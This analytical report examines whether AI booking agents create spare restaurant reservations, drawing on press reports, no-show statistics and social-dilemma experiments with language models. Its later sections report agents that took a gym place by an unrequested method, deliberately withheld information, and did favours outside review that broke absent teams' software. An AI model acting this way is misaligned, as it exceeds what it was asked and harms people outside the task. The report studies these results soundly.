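In November 2026 Grub Street, a New York food publication, asked restaurateurs how their customers were using AI. Barmann (2026) reports their answers in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of New York's Golden Steer, said that AI bookings had "the highest likelihood of cancellation" and were the most prone to errors. One such error is booking a table for five for a party of two.

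Booking a table for five for a couple is a harder mistake for developers to catch than booking the wrong night, because they usually learn about mistakes from annoyed users. The couple may not notice anything wrong, while the restaurant loses three seats for the evening and may not know which company made the agent.

Signorelli's remark about cancellations is the closest thing to a real restaurant's report of spare bookings, but the cancellations have at least three possible explanations. Users may be holding tables as options, cancelling because the agent booked the wrong thing, or simply changing their plans. How early they cancel also matters.

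Barmann reports that restaurateurs also complained about cancellation fee disputes, in which some customers send several pages of legal-sounding argument and demand the money back. Similar stories appear in *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* (אדלסון, 2026), a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet. One customer disputed a cancellation fee with a document that looked like a formal warning from a law firm. Another, unhappy with an apology that came without a credit, sent a long reply and forgot to delete the chatbot's answer from the top.

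אדלסון reports that an executive at a large restaurant group estimates, from the style of the complaint letters she receives, that chatbots write about half of them. The customer still decides to complain and sends the letter, so a chatbot that drafts one is not a booking agent.

The letters still matter for spare bookings because they could weaken the fees that discourage people from making them. Suppose a spare is worth £5 to a diner and the restaurant charges £20 for a late cancellation, which makes the spare a bad deal. If the diner expects a well-written letter to get the fee waived four times out of five, the expected fee falls to £4 and the spare becomes worth holding. Nobody has published how often such letters work. Some are surely justified, and the man in Los Angeles would have had good reason to write one.

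### AI callers in London

On 28 November 2026 The Guardian reported that agents were calling London restaurants and that some owners were returning to telephone bookings. The call described in most detail was to Dave Strauss at Bouchon Racine, who answers the phone himself from eleven each morning. According to Faisal, he argued with the AI caller and told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back. His demand may not prevent further calls unless the agent's developer keeps a list of businesses that don't want them.

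The story appeared the week Meta launched Muse in Britain, and Kowalski's headline places the restaurants' complaints after that launch. But by the latest published terms, Muse's calling feature covered American businesses and paying American subscribers, so Strauss's caller could well have been a different agent.

Returning to telephone bookings also looks like an odd defence, since the agent in this call had used the telephone. Taking tables off the web stops software from checking a page thousands of times, and it lets staff ask questions. It also makes diners spend a few minutes on each booking, which could discourage some spare bookings. But an agent with a synthetic voice can wait on hold without inconveniencing its user, so the extra effort falls mostly on people who make their own calls. It is hardest on diners who are deaf or who are at work when the restaurant answers its phone.

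Before personal agents were common, Cote, a steakhouse in New York, moved some of its bookings to the phone because of resale bots and hired two extra people to check its reservations every day, Gizmodo reported.

Business Quarter reported on 30 November that operators were having difficulties with automated requests, but that no comprehensive UK figures existed, so it isn't clear how many British restaurants are affected. A single AI call does a restaurant little harm if the diner turns up, and Strauss complained mainly about having to talk to a machine. Whether the calls become a real burden depends on how many there are.

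### Blocks by airlines and shops

United Airlines went further than any restaurant in these stories. In November 2026 it banned unauthorised agents from booking flights, checking in passengers or changing accounts, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), which relays CBS News. United objected to agents having access to customers' personal information, including payment details.

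Jairaj (2026), in *United blocks AI assistants from booking flights*, adds that the airline made allegations about what agents had done to passengers' accounts, and that an agent that bypasses checks meant for people could cause legal and safety problems. United has a commercial interest in dealing directly with its passengers, so its allegations need the same caution as a restaurateur's. The allegations concern security rather than agents holding seats that their users might not take. Airlines usually take payment at booking, so holding a spare seat costs much more than holding a spare table.

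Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reported in October, citing The Verge, that other companies are shutting agents out. By 2 December, online businesses such as eBay were preparing policies to block personal agents, and some users were finding ways around them, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026). Those workarounds make the problem harder to measure, because a company will count an agent as a person if it gets past a block by looking like one.

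### How close the reports come to spare bookings

A booking can cause harm because the agent erred, because it served its user well by disadvantaging someone else, or because requests from many considerate users added up. The 2026 reports include all three, though some reports fit more than one.

| Case | Source | Kind of failure | Resemblance to a spare booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of searches an hour for one table | Jackson | Service at others' expense; cumulative harm if many users do it | Weak: the agent was looking for one table |
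| A stranger loses a place at a gym | Sharma | Service at others' expense, which the user didn't request | Weak: the agent took a place but held no extra one |
| A cancelled flight and a $200 restaurant charge | Direct Message News | Mistakes | Weak: the users didn't want the bookings as options |
| Ten luxury items on hold for hours | Radar Digital | Service at others' expense, in a journalist's test | Strong, but in a shop |
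| AI bookings more likely to end in cancellation | Barmann | Unclear | Possibly strong, depending on why and when users cancel |
| A table for five for two people | Barmann | Mistake | None |
| An AI call to a London restaurant | Faisal | Cumulative harm, if there are enough calls | None |
| Access to airline passengers' accounts | Slashdot | Alleged security risk | None |

The gym case is the hardest to classify. Andrew got what he had asked for, so in a narrow sense the agent served him well. But it used a method he hadn't requested, and he ended up in the news as the man whose software hacked a gym. If the agent had better understood what Andrew wanted, it probably wouldn't have done this, but better understanding wouldn't stop an agent from booking three tables for a user who really does want all three.

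None of these reports describes an agent that booked several restaurants for one evening and cancelled all but one. That is only slightly reassuring, because such cases would rarely be noticed. The user has no reason to complain, and each restaurant sees one ordinary booking and one ordinary cancellation, and can't tell that the diner is eating somewhere else. Mistakes are much easier to notice because they make users angry, so the press would probably carry more stories about mistakes than about spare bookings even if spare bookings were far more common.

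Spare bookings could not become very common without anyone noticing. If a large share of diners held them, late cancellations would rise sharply across restaurants, and owners would complain whether or not they blamed AI. Signorelli's remark might be an early sign of such a rise, but it comes from only one owner, and a small rise would be easy to miss.

### Why the reports can't give a rate

The number of headlines also overstates the number of incidents, because the same few are reported several times. The gym story appeared in several outlets but seems to have one origin. Barmann's account comes from Grub Street, and the ynet article overlaps with it so closely that the two probably share some interviews.

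Most of the people quoted also have something at stake. Restaurateurs want fewer disputes over fees and more sympathy for charging them. Resy benefits if diners distrust outside agents and use its own connector. Users who want a refund are better off if the agent was to blame. They may still be telling the truth, but nobody in these stories was responsible for counting successes as well as failures.

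Even an honest restaurateur could overestimate how often AI bookings go wrong, because staff can't reliably recognise them. Suppose agents make 100 bookings at a restaurant and get five wrong. The staff recognise all five as AI bookings from their odd details, but recognise only ten of the other 95. They would then know of 15 AI bookings and put the error rate at one in three, when it is actually one in twenty.

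Cancellations are just as hard to compare fairly. Suppose people and agents both cancel 10 per cent of tables booked within the week and 30 per cent of tables booked a month ahead. If users mainly send agents after tables that are hard to get, agents might make 80 per cent of their bookings a month ahead, while people make only 20 per cent of theirs that early. Agents would then cancel 26 per cent of their bookings overall and people 14 per cent, even though both cancel equally often when they book equally early. Signorelli's observation could therefore be accurate without being evidence of how agents behave.

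It can also be impossible to tell a diner's own agent from a reseller's bot, or either from a crowd of people. Barmann tried to book at Julius' Castle, a San Francisco restaurant, when it released its tables at noon on a Monday. Every time slot he picked was already taken, and a month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds. The week before, diners had similar trouble booking a one-night pizza event at the restaurant A16, and one lost a table for two at the checkout in two seconds.

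Barmann found it hard to believe that people had made all these bookings, but they might have. A restaurant with 20 tables and two sittings a night has 1,200 bookings to offer over 30 days. If 3,000 people are ready to book at noon, the tables could easily go in 90 seconds. It matters a lot to the restaurant who books. People who book for themselves, directly or through an agent, mostly want dinner, so the room would probably be full, but a table that resellers can't sell may stay empty.

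### What a platform could publish

A booking platform could answer many of these questions from its own records. Resy has already compared bots and brokers with its general users, and reports that they have four times the no-show rate and twice the late cancellation rate. Nobody has published comparable figures for agents that book for real diners.

The connectors are the easiest place to start, because the platform knows which bookings came through them. For each connector, Resy could publish the number of bookings and the shares that ended in a meal, an early cancellation, a late cancellation or a no-show. It would have to compare these with bookings that people made themselves at the same restaurants, equally far ahead and for parties of the same size. It would be better still to follow the same diners before and after they started using an agent, so that differences between diners aren't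 mistaken for an effect of the software.

This wouldn't take much data. By the usual statistical standards, Resy would need about 900 bookings of each kind to tell a 20 per cent cancellation rate from a 15 per cent one, and about 5,300 of each to tell a 4 per cent no-show rate from a 3 per cent one. Resy has more than 25,000 venues. If a quarter of them each received one booking through ChatGPT in a month, that would be enough for both comparisons.

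The most direct measure of spare bookings is how often one diner holds tables at two restaurants for overlapping hours. Resy could count these overlaps among its own restaurants, compare diners who use agents with those who don't, and report how many hours before dinner the extra bookings were cancelled. It would miss a diner who holds one table on Resy and another on OpenTable, which the agent's developer is better placed to see. Muse logs its actions wherever it books, so Meta could count the tables Muse holds for each dinner its users eat.

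Connector figures would probably make agents look better than they are, because agents that book through an official link are easier to trace and have more to lose by misbehaving. Agents that use a browser may be counted as people, which would make the gap between agents and people look smaller still. Some no-shows for ChatGPT bookings may come from users who wrongly thought ChatGPT would cancel for them.

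Restaurants would have to supply the last figure themselves. If a party cancels at 7:00 and a couple without a booking takes the table at 7:10, the table was empty for just ten minutes, but the platform may record only the cancellation.

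## Records from earlier bots and other overloaded queues

Booking companies have counted human no-shows for years. Their figures provide a baseline for judging whether agents have made the problem worse, though most come from companies that sell remedies for no-shows.

### No-shows and late cancellations among human diners

The largest recent count of no-shows comes from Resos, which sells booking software. Between August 2025 and July 2026, 2.33 per cent of the parties due at 2,417 restaurants did not turn up. The rate was 1.48 per cent in Britain and 3.17 per cent in the United States, and it ranged from 0.49 per cent in Switzerland to 5.88 per cent in France.

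Late cancellations were more than three times as common as no-shows. Of every 100 bookings that diners made, about 85 ended in a meal, six in an early cancellation, seven in a cancellation with less than 24 hours' notice and two in a no-show. Resos does not know how many of the released tables restaurants refilled.

The first personal agents appeared during this period, so agents may have made a few of those bookings. But older records don't suggest that diners used to be more reliable. OpenTable's no-show rate for online bookings was 4.6 per cent in the US (Jennings, 2017, *OpenTable seeks to reduce no-shows*) and 4.4 per cent in Britain in 2018 (OpenTable, 2019). In Singapore, diners cancelled 19 per cent of the 731,927 bookings in Oddle's *Singapore Reservation & Loyalty Industry Report 2025*.

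Other sources give much higher figures. *Are Reservations Recommended?* (Alexandrov and Lariviere, 2011) cites no-show rates of 3 to 15 per cent at one restaurant, and of up to 40 per cent on New Year's Eve. Bloom Intelligence's *Restaurant No-Shows in 2026* points out that figures of 15 or 20 per cent usually come from surveys of restaurateurs, who remember their worst nights and often count cancellations as no-shows.

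| Source | Bookings covered | No-shows | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings | OpenTable, US, online, reported 2017 | 4.6% | Not given |
| OpenTable | UK, online, 2018 | 4.4% | Not given |
| Bloom Intelligence | About 50 locations, January 2025 to August 2026 | 3.7% | 15% |
| Resos | 2,417 restaurants, 54% of bookings in the UK, August 2025 to July 2026 | 2.33% of bookings not cancelled | 13%, of which over half were late |
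| Oddle | Singapore, 2025 report | Not given | 19%, including 5% within two hours |

Agents could make a real difference without showing up in totals like these. Suppose agents made one booking in ten, and their users cancelled late twice as often as everyone else. The late-cancellation rate at the Resos restaurants would rise by roughly a tenth, from about 7.3 to 8.1 per cent. The restaurants' no-show rate already varies by twice as much between August, the best month, and January, the worst.

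Some people held spare bookings long before they had agents. The Counter's *New PSA targets gastronomic ghosters*, about a 2017 OpenTable campaign, teased readers for booking three restaurants for one Friday and skipping two. In Fine Dining Lovers' *The Golden Age of Dining Has a Commitment Problem*, a Brooklyn restaurateur dates the habit to the 1990s, and a Los Angeles owner says missing diners sometimes tell him they went to a different restaurant. In the invented town, where booking a spare by hand cost £6 and was worth £5, nobody held one until agents arrived. Real towns had some spare bookings before then, though nobody has counted how many, so they may be closer to a tipping point than the example suggests.

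The same article shows how much the cost of a cancellation depends on whether the restaurant can refill the table. Jason Cichonski, who owns two restaurants in Philadelphia, loses 20 to 30 per cent of his bookings on the day but usually replaces them with walk-ins. Maude and the Bear, in Staunton, Virginia, has a long waiting list, but most of its diners come from out of town. Washington is nearly three hours away by car, so when a party doesn't show up, nobody on the list can arrive in time.

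### What online booking changed

Online booking is a useful precedent for agents because it also removed most of the effort of reserving a table. OpenTable's figures suggest that this did not increase no-shows. In the US, 5.7 per cent of telephone bookings ended in a no-show, compared with 4.6 per cent of OpenTable bookings, and in Britain the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. The Counter also reports OpenTable's claim that its technology cuts no-shows by 20 per cent. The American rate for OpenTable bookings is 19 per cent lower than the rate for telephone bookings, so the claim may rest on that comparison. If so, it compares two groups of diners and does not show that booking online made anyone more reliable.

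Bloom Intelligence, which sells marketing software to restaurants, found the opposite. Online bookings had a no-show rate of 3.9 per cent, against 3.0 per cent for telephone bookings, and diners cancelled 16.3 per cent of online bookings, against 9.3 per cent of those made by telephone. Bloom argues that people more readily abandon a booking that was easy to make. But its telephone bookings averaged 7.2 people and its online bookings 3.3, and large parties are more reliable. If half the telephone bookings were for seven or more people and the rest for one or two, party size alone would give them a no-show rate of about 3.2 per cent, close to the actual figure.

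A rise in cancellations isn't necessarily bad either, because some diners who cancel with one tap would otherwise have missed the booking without telling the restaurant. But others may book tables they don't much want because cancelling is easy, and agents could have both effects.

OpenTable also reports that its users were 40 per cent less likely to miss a booking than people who booked through a search engine. The company has an interest in this result, which it credits to its reminders and its practice of banning anyone who misses four bookings. A reminder sent to an agent helps only if the agent acts on it or passes it on.

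### How many no-shows open booking can survive

Alexandrov and Lariviere also worked out when a restaurant should stop taking reservations. In their model, reservations help on slow nights because some people would rather stay at home than risk being turned away, but they hurt on busy nights because the restaurant turns walk-ins away to keep tables for people who never come.

Suppose a restaurant can seat 150 parties, and 100 parties consider going on a slow night and 200 on a busy one. The parties can't tell in advance which it will be. Without reservations, at least three-quarters of them will still turn up. If fewer did, there would be room for everyone who came even on a busy night, so nobody would have a reason to stay away.

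Now let a share *n* of the people with reservations fail to come. Reservations then bring in at most 25 − 100*n* extra parties on a slow night, and cost the restaurant 150*n* parties on a busy one. If the two kinds of night are equally likely, reservations cannot pay once

25 − 100*n* < 150*n*,

which means once *n* is above 10 per cent. If nine nights in ten are busy, the limit is only 1.7 per cent.

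The Resos average of 2.33 per cent is well below the first limit but above the second. If agents raised the rate, popular restaurants would therefore have the strongest reason to give up open booking, and some had already restricted it. Audrey Claire in Philadelphia, for example, took reservations only on weekdays. The limits are too strict for many real restaurants, because the calculation assumes that restaurants cannot refill a missing party's table, overbook or charge a fee.

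### From one diner's script to a resale market

One of the closest forerunners of a personal agent was a script that Diogo Mónica, a security engineer at the payments company Square, wrote to get a table at State Bird Provisions in San Francisco. According to Consumerist's *Sick Of Losing Dinner Reservations To Bots, Engineer Creates A Better Bot* (2013), his first version only emailed him when a table came free. Then he noticed that the restaurant released reservations at four in the morning and that the good times were all gone by 4:01. He concluded that other people's bots were taking them, changed his script to book tables automatically, and published the code so that others could use it.

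Mónica's story fits the contest in which each agent must try harder because the others do, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. BuzzFeed News' *Why Robots Are Stealing Your Dinner Reservations* reports that Urbanspoon, the booking platform, said its data did not support his findings but declined to publish that data. According to Fortune (2014), another programmer, named Hung, got into State Bird so often that the restaurant for a time cancelled every reservation he made.

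Both men wanted the tables for their own dinners. Other people saw that they could sell free reservations, and by 2011 companies called TableXchange and Today's Epicure had tried to build markets for them. In 2014 the app Killer Rezzy charged $25 for a table for four in New York, and Resy charged $20 for a table for two at Empellón Taqueria at 8:00 on a Saturday night. Fortune doubted that diners would pay when OpenTable showed free reservations at 7:00, 8:00 and 8:15.

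The best-known marketplace, Appointment Trader, opened in 2021. The Independent reports that a table for two at 4 Charles Prime Rib, where an agent later searched hundreds of times an hour, could cost nearly $1,000. More typical prices were $80 to $100, according to FOX Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, and the site kept 20 or 30 per cent. Market Realist, drawing on The New Yorker, puts a year's resales at about $6 million. At typical prices, that would be 60,000 to 75,000 tables.

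Bots made reselling reservations faster, but some people also did it for profit without them. Longreads' *Why You Can't Get a Restaurant Reservation* (2024) describes people who sat at their laptops every morning booking tables under various names, and others who borrowed their parents' exclusive credit cards and had the cards' concierges make the bookings. One student, who told The New Yorker he had made $70,000 in a year, put on accents when restaurants began to recognise his voice.

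Resale harms a restaurant most when the reseller can't find a buyer. Amy Zhou, who runs operations for the company behind the steakhouse Cote, told FOX Business that 5 to 10 per cent of bookings normally end in a no-show, but that this rose to 25 per cent in 2023, "seemingly overnight". Resellers had often given invalid card details, so the restaurant couldn't collect its no-show fee. This problem led Cote to hire people to vet its bookings.

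The 25 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Resy's finding that bots and brokers miss bookings at four times the ordinary rate. If Cote's ordinary rate was 10 per cent and its resellers' rate was 40 per cent, resellers would have needed to hold half of all its bookings. If the ordinary rate was 5 per cent, the overall rate would have reached only 20 per cent even if resellers had held every booking. Either Cote's resellers missed bookings unusually often or the figure is a loose estimate.

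Jonas Frey, Appointment Trader's founder, denies that the site causes no-shows. Sellers who list more than ten tables must sell at least half of them before they can list more, and the site bans those who sell less than a quarter. These limits discourage hoarding, but a seller can still list more tables with nearly half unsold. The rule doesn't require sellers to cancel unsold tables, let alone early enough for the restaurant to find other diners.

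### What Resy's figures on resale bots measure

In early 2025, soon after New York's law against unauthorised resale took effect, Resy's chief executive, Pablo Rivero, told FOX Business that the problem affected less than 2 per cent of the restaurants on its platform. If Resy then had about 25,000 venues, that would be fewer than 500. Rivero also said that a task force set up the year before had already halved no-shows, but only those caused by bots.

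Resy later reported that no-shows by accounts it had closed because they seemed to belong to resellers or bots fell by 90 per cent between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. It credited both its detection software and the New York law. The number would also fall if resellers got better at avoiding detection, which they have an incentive to do, so the true improvement may well be smaller.

Resy also advertises that it blocked more than 830 million bots in the first quarter of 2025, though its small print describes these as instances of bot traffic. A program that checks a page ten times a second makes about 78 million requests in 90 days, so 11 such programs could account for the whole total. The figure is a rough indication of the load on Resy's computers, but a poor measure of how many tables diners lost.

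A diner's own agent should do much less damage per user than a reseller, because it books one dinner and perhaps a spare, while a reseller wants every table that might sell. The agent also gives the diner's real name and card, so a restaurant that charges for no-shows can charge the diner.

Those differences also make a spare booking harder to catch. Rivero's example of an obvious bot was one that made 100 reservations in two seconds, and a diner's agent doesn't need to make that many bookings that quickly.

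The harm could also reach far more restaurants. Reselling pays only where people will buy a table, which is probably why it affected so few of Resy's venues. But a spare booking at an ordinary bistro can be useful to the diner who holds it even if nobody would buy it. A million people who each held one spare booking a month would create 12 million a year, compared with the 60,000 to 75,000 tables that Appointment Trader may have resold. Many would be at restaurants with no waiting list to fill the empty tables.

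### Too many papers at arXiv

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before journal review, already has a queue of this kind, with a great many real people each asking for more. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling took about eight years. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

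Boboris explains that the work of writing a paper used to limit, in practice, how many one person could submit. Moderators dealt individually with the few people who submitted far more. AI tools have removed much of that work, just as a booking agent removes the trouble of holding a second table. Some of the extra papers are presumably good work that researchers can now finish sooner, but arXiv also reports more thin papers and more studies split into several articles.

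Much of the harm falls on other researchers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers by other people can wait days or weeks. arXiv had already stopped accepting some kinds of computer science article, required newcomers to find an endorser, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work.

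On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which Avasthi (2026) criticises. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

One possible reason is that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different members submit. But the total could have risen without any evasion, because many researchers who had never come near the limit could still submit more than before. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach October's figure.

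The record doesn't prove that the cap failed. Nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted in October without it, and Boboris presents it as a stopgap that shares moderators' time more fairly. If the heaviest submitters sent fewer papers and thousands of others sent one more, the queue could become both fairer and longer. A limit on each diner's bookings would have the same weakness. It would stop someone from holding 20 tables but do little about 10,000 people who each began to hold two, unless the limit was one table and applied across every platform.

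arXiv has some advantages over a restaurant. It can recruit more moderators or give them better tools, and a paper that appears two weeks late has usually lost little of its value. Its moderators can also read a paper before they accept it, whereas a spare booking looks like any other.

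## Experiments with language models in social dilemmas

Booking records and older queues don't show whether an AI agent would pass up a gain for its user to spare other people a loss. Researchers have tested something similar by having language models play social dilemmas for points. Most of these models aren't acting for a user, and no restaurant loses a table. But a model that holds back in these games gives up points, and researchers can repeat the games with different models.

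### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what the others took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently.

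The agents can safely take 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, which gives each agent 120 tons over the 12-month game. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons.

Piatti and colleagues ran this game and two equivalents, about a pasture and a polluted river, five times each with 15 models. GPT-4o agents did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus agents at 46.7 per cent. Agents using most of the other models never kept it going that long, and several models' agents used it all up in the first month.

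Selfishness doesn't explain these failures well, because even a completely selfish agent would do better by leaving fish in the lake. Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they couldn't work out how a large catch would affect later ones. A spare booking is a harder test of restraint because, in the invented town, holding one leaves a diner better off whatever other diners do. Foresight alone would therefore not lead an agent to give it up.

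Talking reduced the agents' overuse by 21 per cent. Universalisation, which means considering what would happen if everybody did the same, also helped. But the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. In one of the better runs, the four used their monthly meeting to persuade the newcomer to catch less, but diners' agents have no such meeting.

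Researchers still use GovSim, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but newer models have replaced those in the original test.

### Models that keep their tokens

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a game in which an agent earns less by showing restraint. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents receive 20 tokens apiece and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pot, an agent that puts in a token gets back 0.23 of a token, and the other six get 1.37 between them. The group earns the most if every agent gives everything, but each agent earns more by giving nothing.

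In each round the agents also chose between two groups, only one of which let its members pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts included the rules and the history of play but no goal for the agents.

Four ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) never free-rode, which the researchers defined as giving five tokens or fewer. Llama gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the game was based on. Several *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much less. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode 69 per cent of the time, and o1-preview 51 per cent. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

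These results are weaker evidence against reasoning than the paper's title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting, compared with five runs of the others. The o3-mini model free-rode 30 per cent of the time on the highest setting, 7 per cent on the lowest and never on the middle one, so free-riding did not rise steadily with more reasoning.

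To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model mostly rewarded. This difference could matter for restaurant bookings, where good manners depend partly on other people's disapproval.

### Recent models defect unless the rules change

By 2026 the difference between the two kinds of model had largely disappeared. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player version of the common pot, a game that depends on trusting a partner to share, and a pricing game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. They repeated every match-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. On their scale, 0 is the score when everybody defects and 1 is the score when everybody cooperates.

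When the models played each game only once, they averaged 0.072. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B nearly always defected, and so did Gemini 3 Flash, whether or not it reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. It did so about half the time, though much less in the common-pot game.

The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting achieves this in a one-shot dilemma. The result is therefore evidence that the models follow instructions more than that they are greedy. It is still relevant to booking, because a developer might well tell an agent to get its user the best possible result. Hardly any of the models' explanations mentioned the other players' welfare.

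Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. A booking version of their Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates each change. Suppose two diners' agents each hold either one table or two for Friday. If both agents hold one, each diner scores 2. If both hold two, each diner scores 1. If only one agent holds two, its diner scores 3 and the other diner scores 0.

In the repeated version of the game, the same two agents compete every Friday and remember what happened. In the experiment, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. An agent that takes two tables on the first Friday scores 3 points. If its rival responds by taking two from then on, the agent scores 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 7. Two agents that always hold one table can expect 10 points each.

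With reputation, each agent meets a new rival every Friday but can look up how that rival behaved before, for example in a record of late cancellations. In a fuller version, the agent also sees how the rival's earlier opponents behaved.

**Mediation.** The agents may hand their decision to a booking service that has published its rule. If both do, the service books one table for each diner. If only one does, the service books two tables for that agent's diner, so the other agent scores 1 instead of 2 if it takes two tables. Handing over the decision is never worse than taking two tables.

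**Contracts.** The agents agree beforehand that anyone who holds two tables will pay the other 2 points. If the rival takes one table, an agent that takes two now scores 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 points it would get for taking one. If the rival takes two, an agent scores 2 by taking one table, because of the payment, and 1 by taking two.

For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. In theory, all four changes allow selfish players to reach full cooperation, but the models did much better with some than with others.

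| Change to the rules | Average score | Score after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, rival's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common, as they might if users kept switching to the most successful agent. Under the original rules, this drives out GPT-4o and most of the remaining cooperation, whereas with repetition, mediation or contracts it drives out the defectors. Competition between developers could therefore help restaurants if the rules already reward restraint.

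Changing partners nearly halved the score, from 0.587 to 0.321. Changing partners is also the more realistic case for booking, since a diner seldom competes with the same people two Fridays in a row. The models made poor use of the records they saw. They were less likely to cooperate with a player that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and more information made the results worse. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models struggled to interpret the records, partly because they had no way to agree on a norm for judging them. He also cautions that other versions of each mechanism might rank differently.

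*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports a broadly similar result from a simulated shopping market, where adding escrow to a reputation system raised welfare and substantially reduced sales of counterfeits. A public record of no-shows might likewise work better if combined with deposits.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, which is more than it would get if everyone cooperated, so it gained partly by leaving other players with less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

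In a follow-up experiment that Tewolde describes, models received a score for how similar they were to their opponent. They generally cooperated more with opponents that seemed similar, as expected from the argument about agents built on one model. But it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or a random one. Models that rely on such scores may therefore cooperate with an opponent that won't cooperate in return.

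### Withholding help that costs nothing

Some considerate acts, such as releasing a table the user no longer wants, neither help nor harm her, so an agent needs a reason other than her interests to do them.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests eight models in a game of this kind. Ten agents running on the same model each hold some of 100 pieces of information, and each needs four particular pieces to finish a task. Agents lose nothing by asking for a piece or by sending one, since the sender keeps a copy. All the agents are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits finished work completes about 204 tasks over 20 rounds.

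Averaged over five runs, agents running on OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17 per cent of that number, while agents running on the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 161. Across the eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance, though eight is a small sample.

An agent might fail here because it is unhelpful or because it is disorganised. To separate the two causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, the o3 agents reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so they could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, the agents reached 15 per cent. The researchers conclude that o3 was withholding information, and they found explicit decisions to withhold it in the private notes of poorly performing agents.

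The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. In the ordinary game its agents answered 95 per cent of requests, yet their output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum when software made the requests automatically. Perhaps the number of requests overwhelmed them. If so, this part of the test measures how well agents handle a heavy workload as well as how willing they are to help.

The remedies were simple. A 10 per cent bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that had been withholding information, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of the disorganised ones. The developer of a booking agent could similarly instruct the agent to release a table as soon as its user no longer wants it, instead of relying on a general instruction to be considerate.

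### Favours at someone else's expense

An agent that readily helps other agents isn't necessarily good for restaurants or other diners. Suppose two diners' agents agree to each hold a spare table for Friday and offer it to the other before cancelling. Both diners gain, and by the standards of most of these games the agents have cooperated. But a couple who wanted one of those tables can't book it, and the restaurant may be left with an empty table.

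In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) measured this kind of harm in shared software projects. Two agents worked on separate tasks, with no common reward and no instruction to help each other. Other teams depended on the same files but were absent. The agents often did each other favours outside the intended review process. On tasks where the obvious favour would break an absent team's software, 43.7 per cent of completed favours broke it, although a safe way to help was always available.

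The models differed widely in the share of their completed favours that were harmful. It ranged from 25 to 50 per cent for GPT-6-Luna, from 52 to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 43 to 75 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash, depending on which practice tasks came first. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was between 0 and 1.4 per cent. Claude often found the safe way to help. It also did fewer favours in this test, but that can't explain the difference, because the percentages count only completed favours.

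Nobody had told the agents about the harm they did to the absent teams, and their own results did not include it. A booking agent usually lacks this information too, because the restaurant doesn't tell it whether anyone took the table it released at seven.

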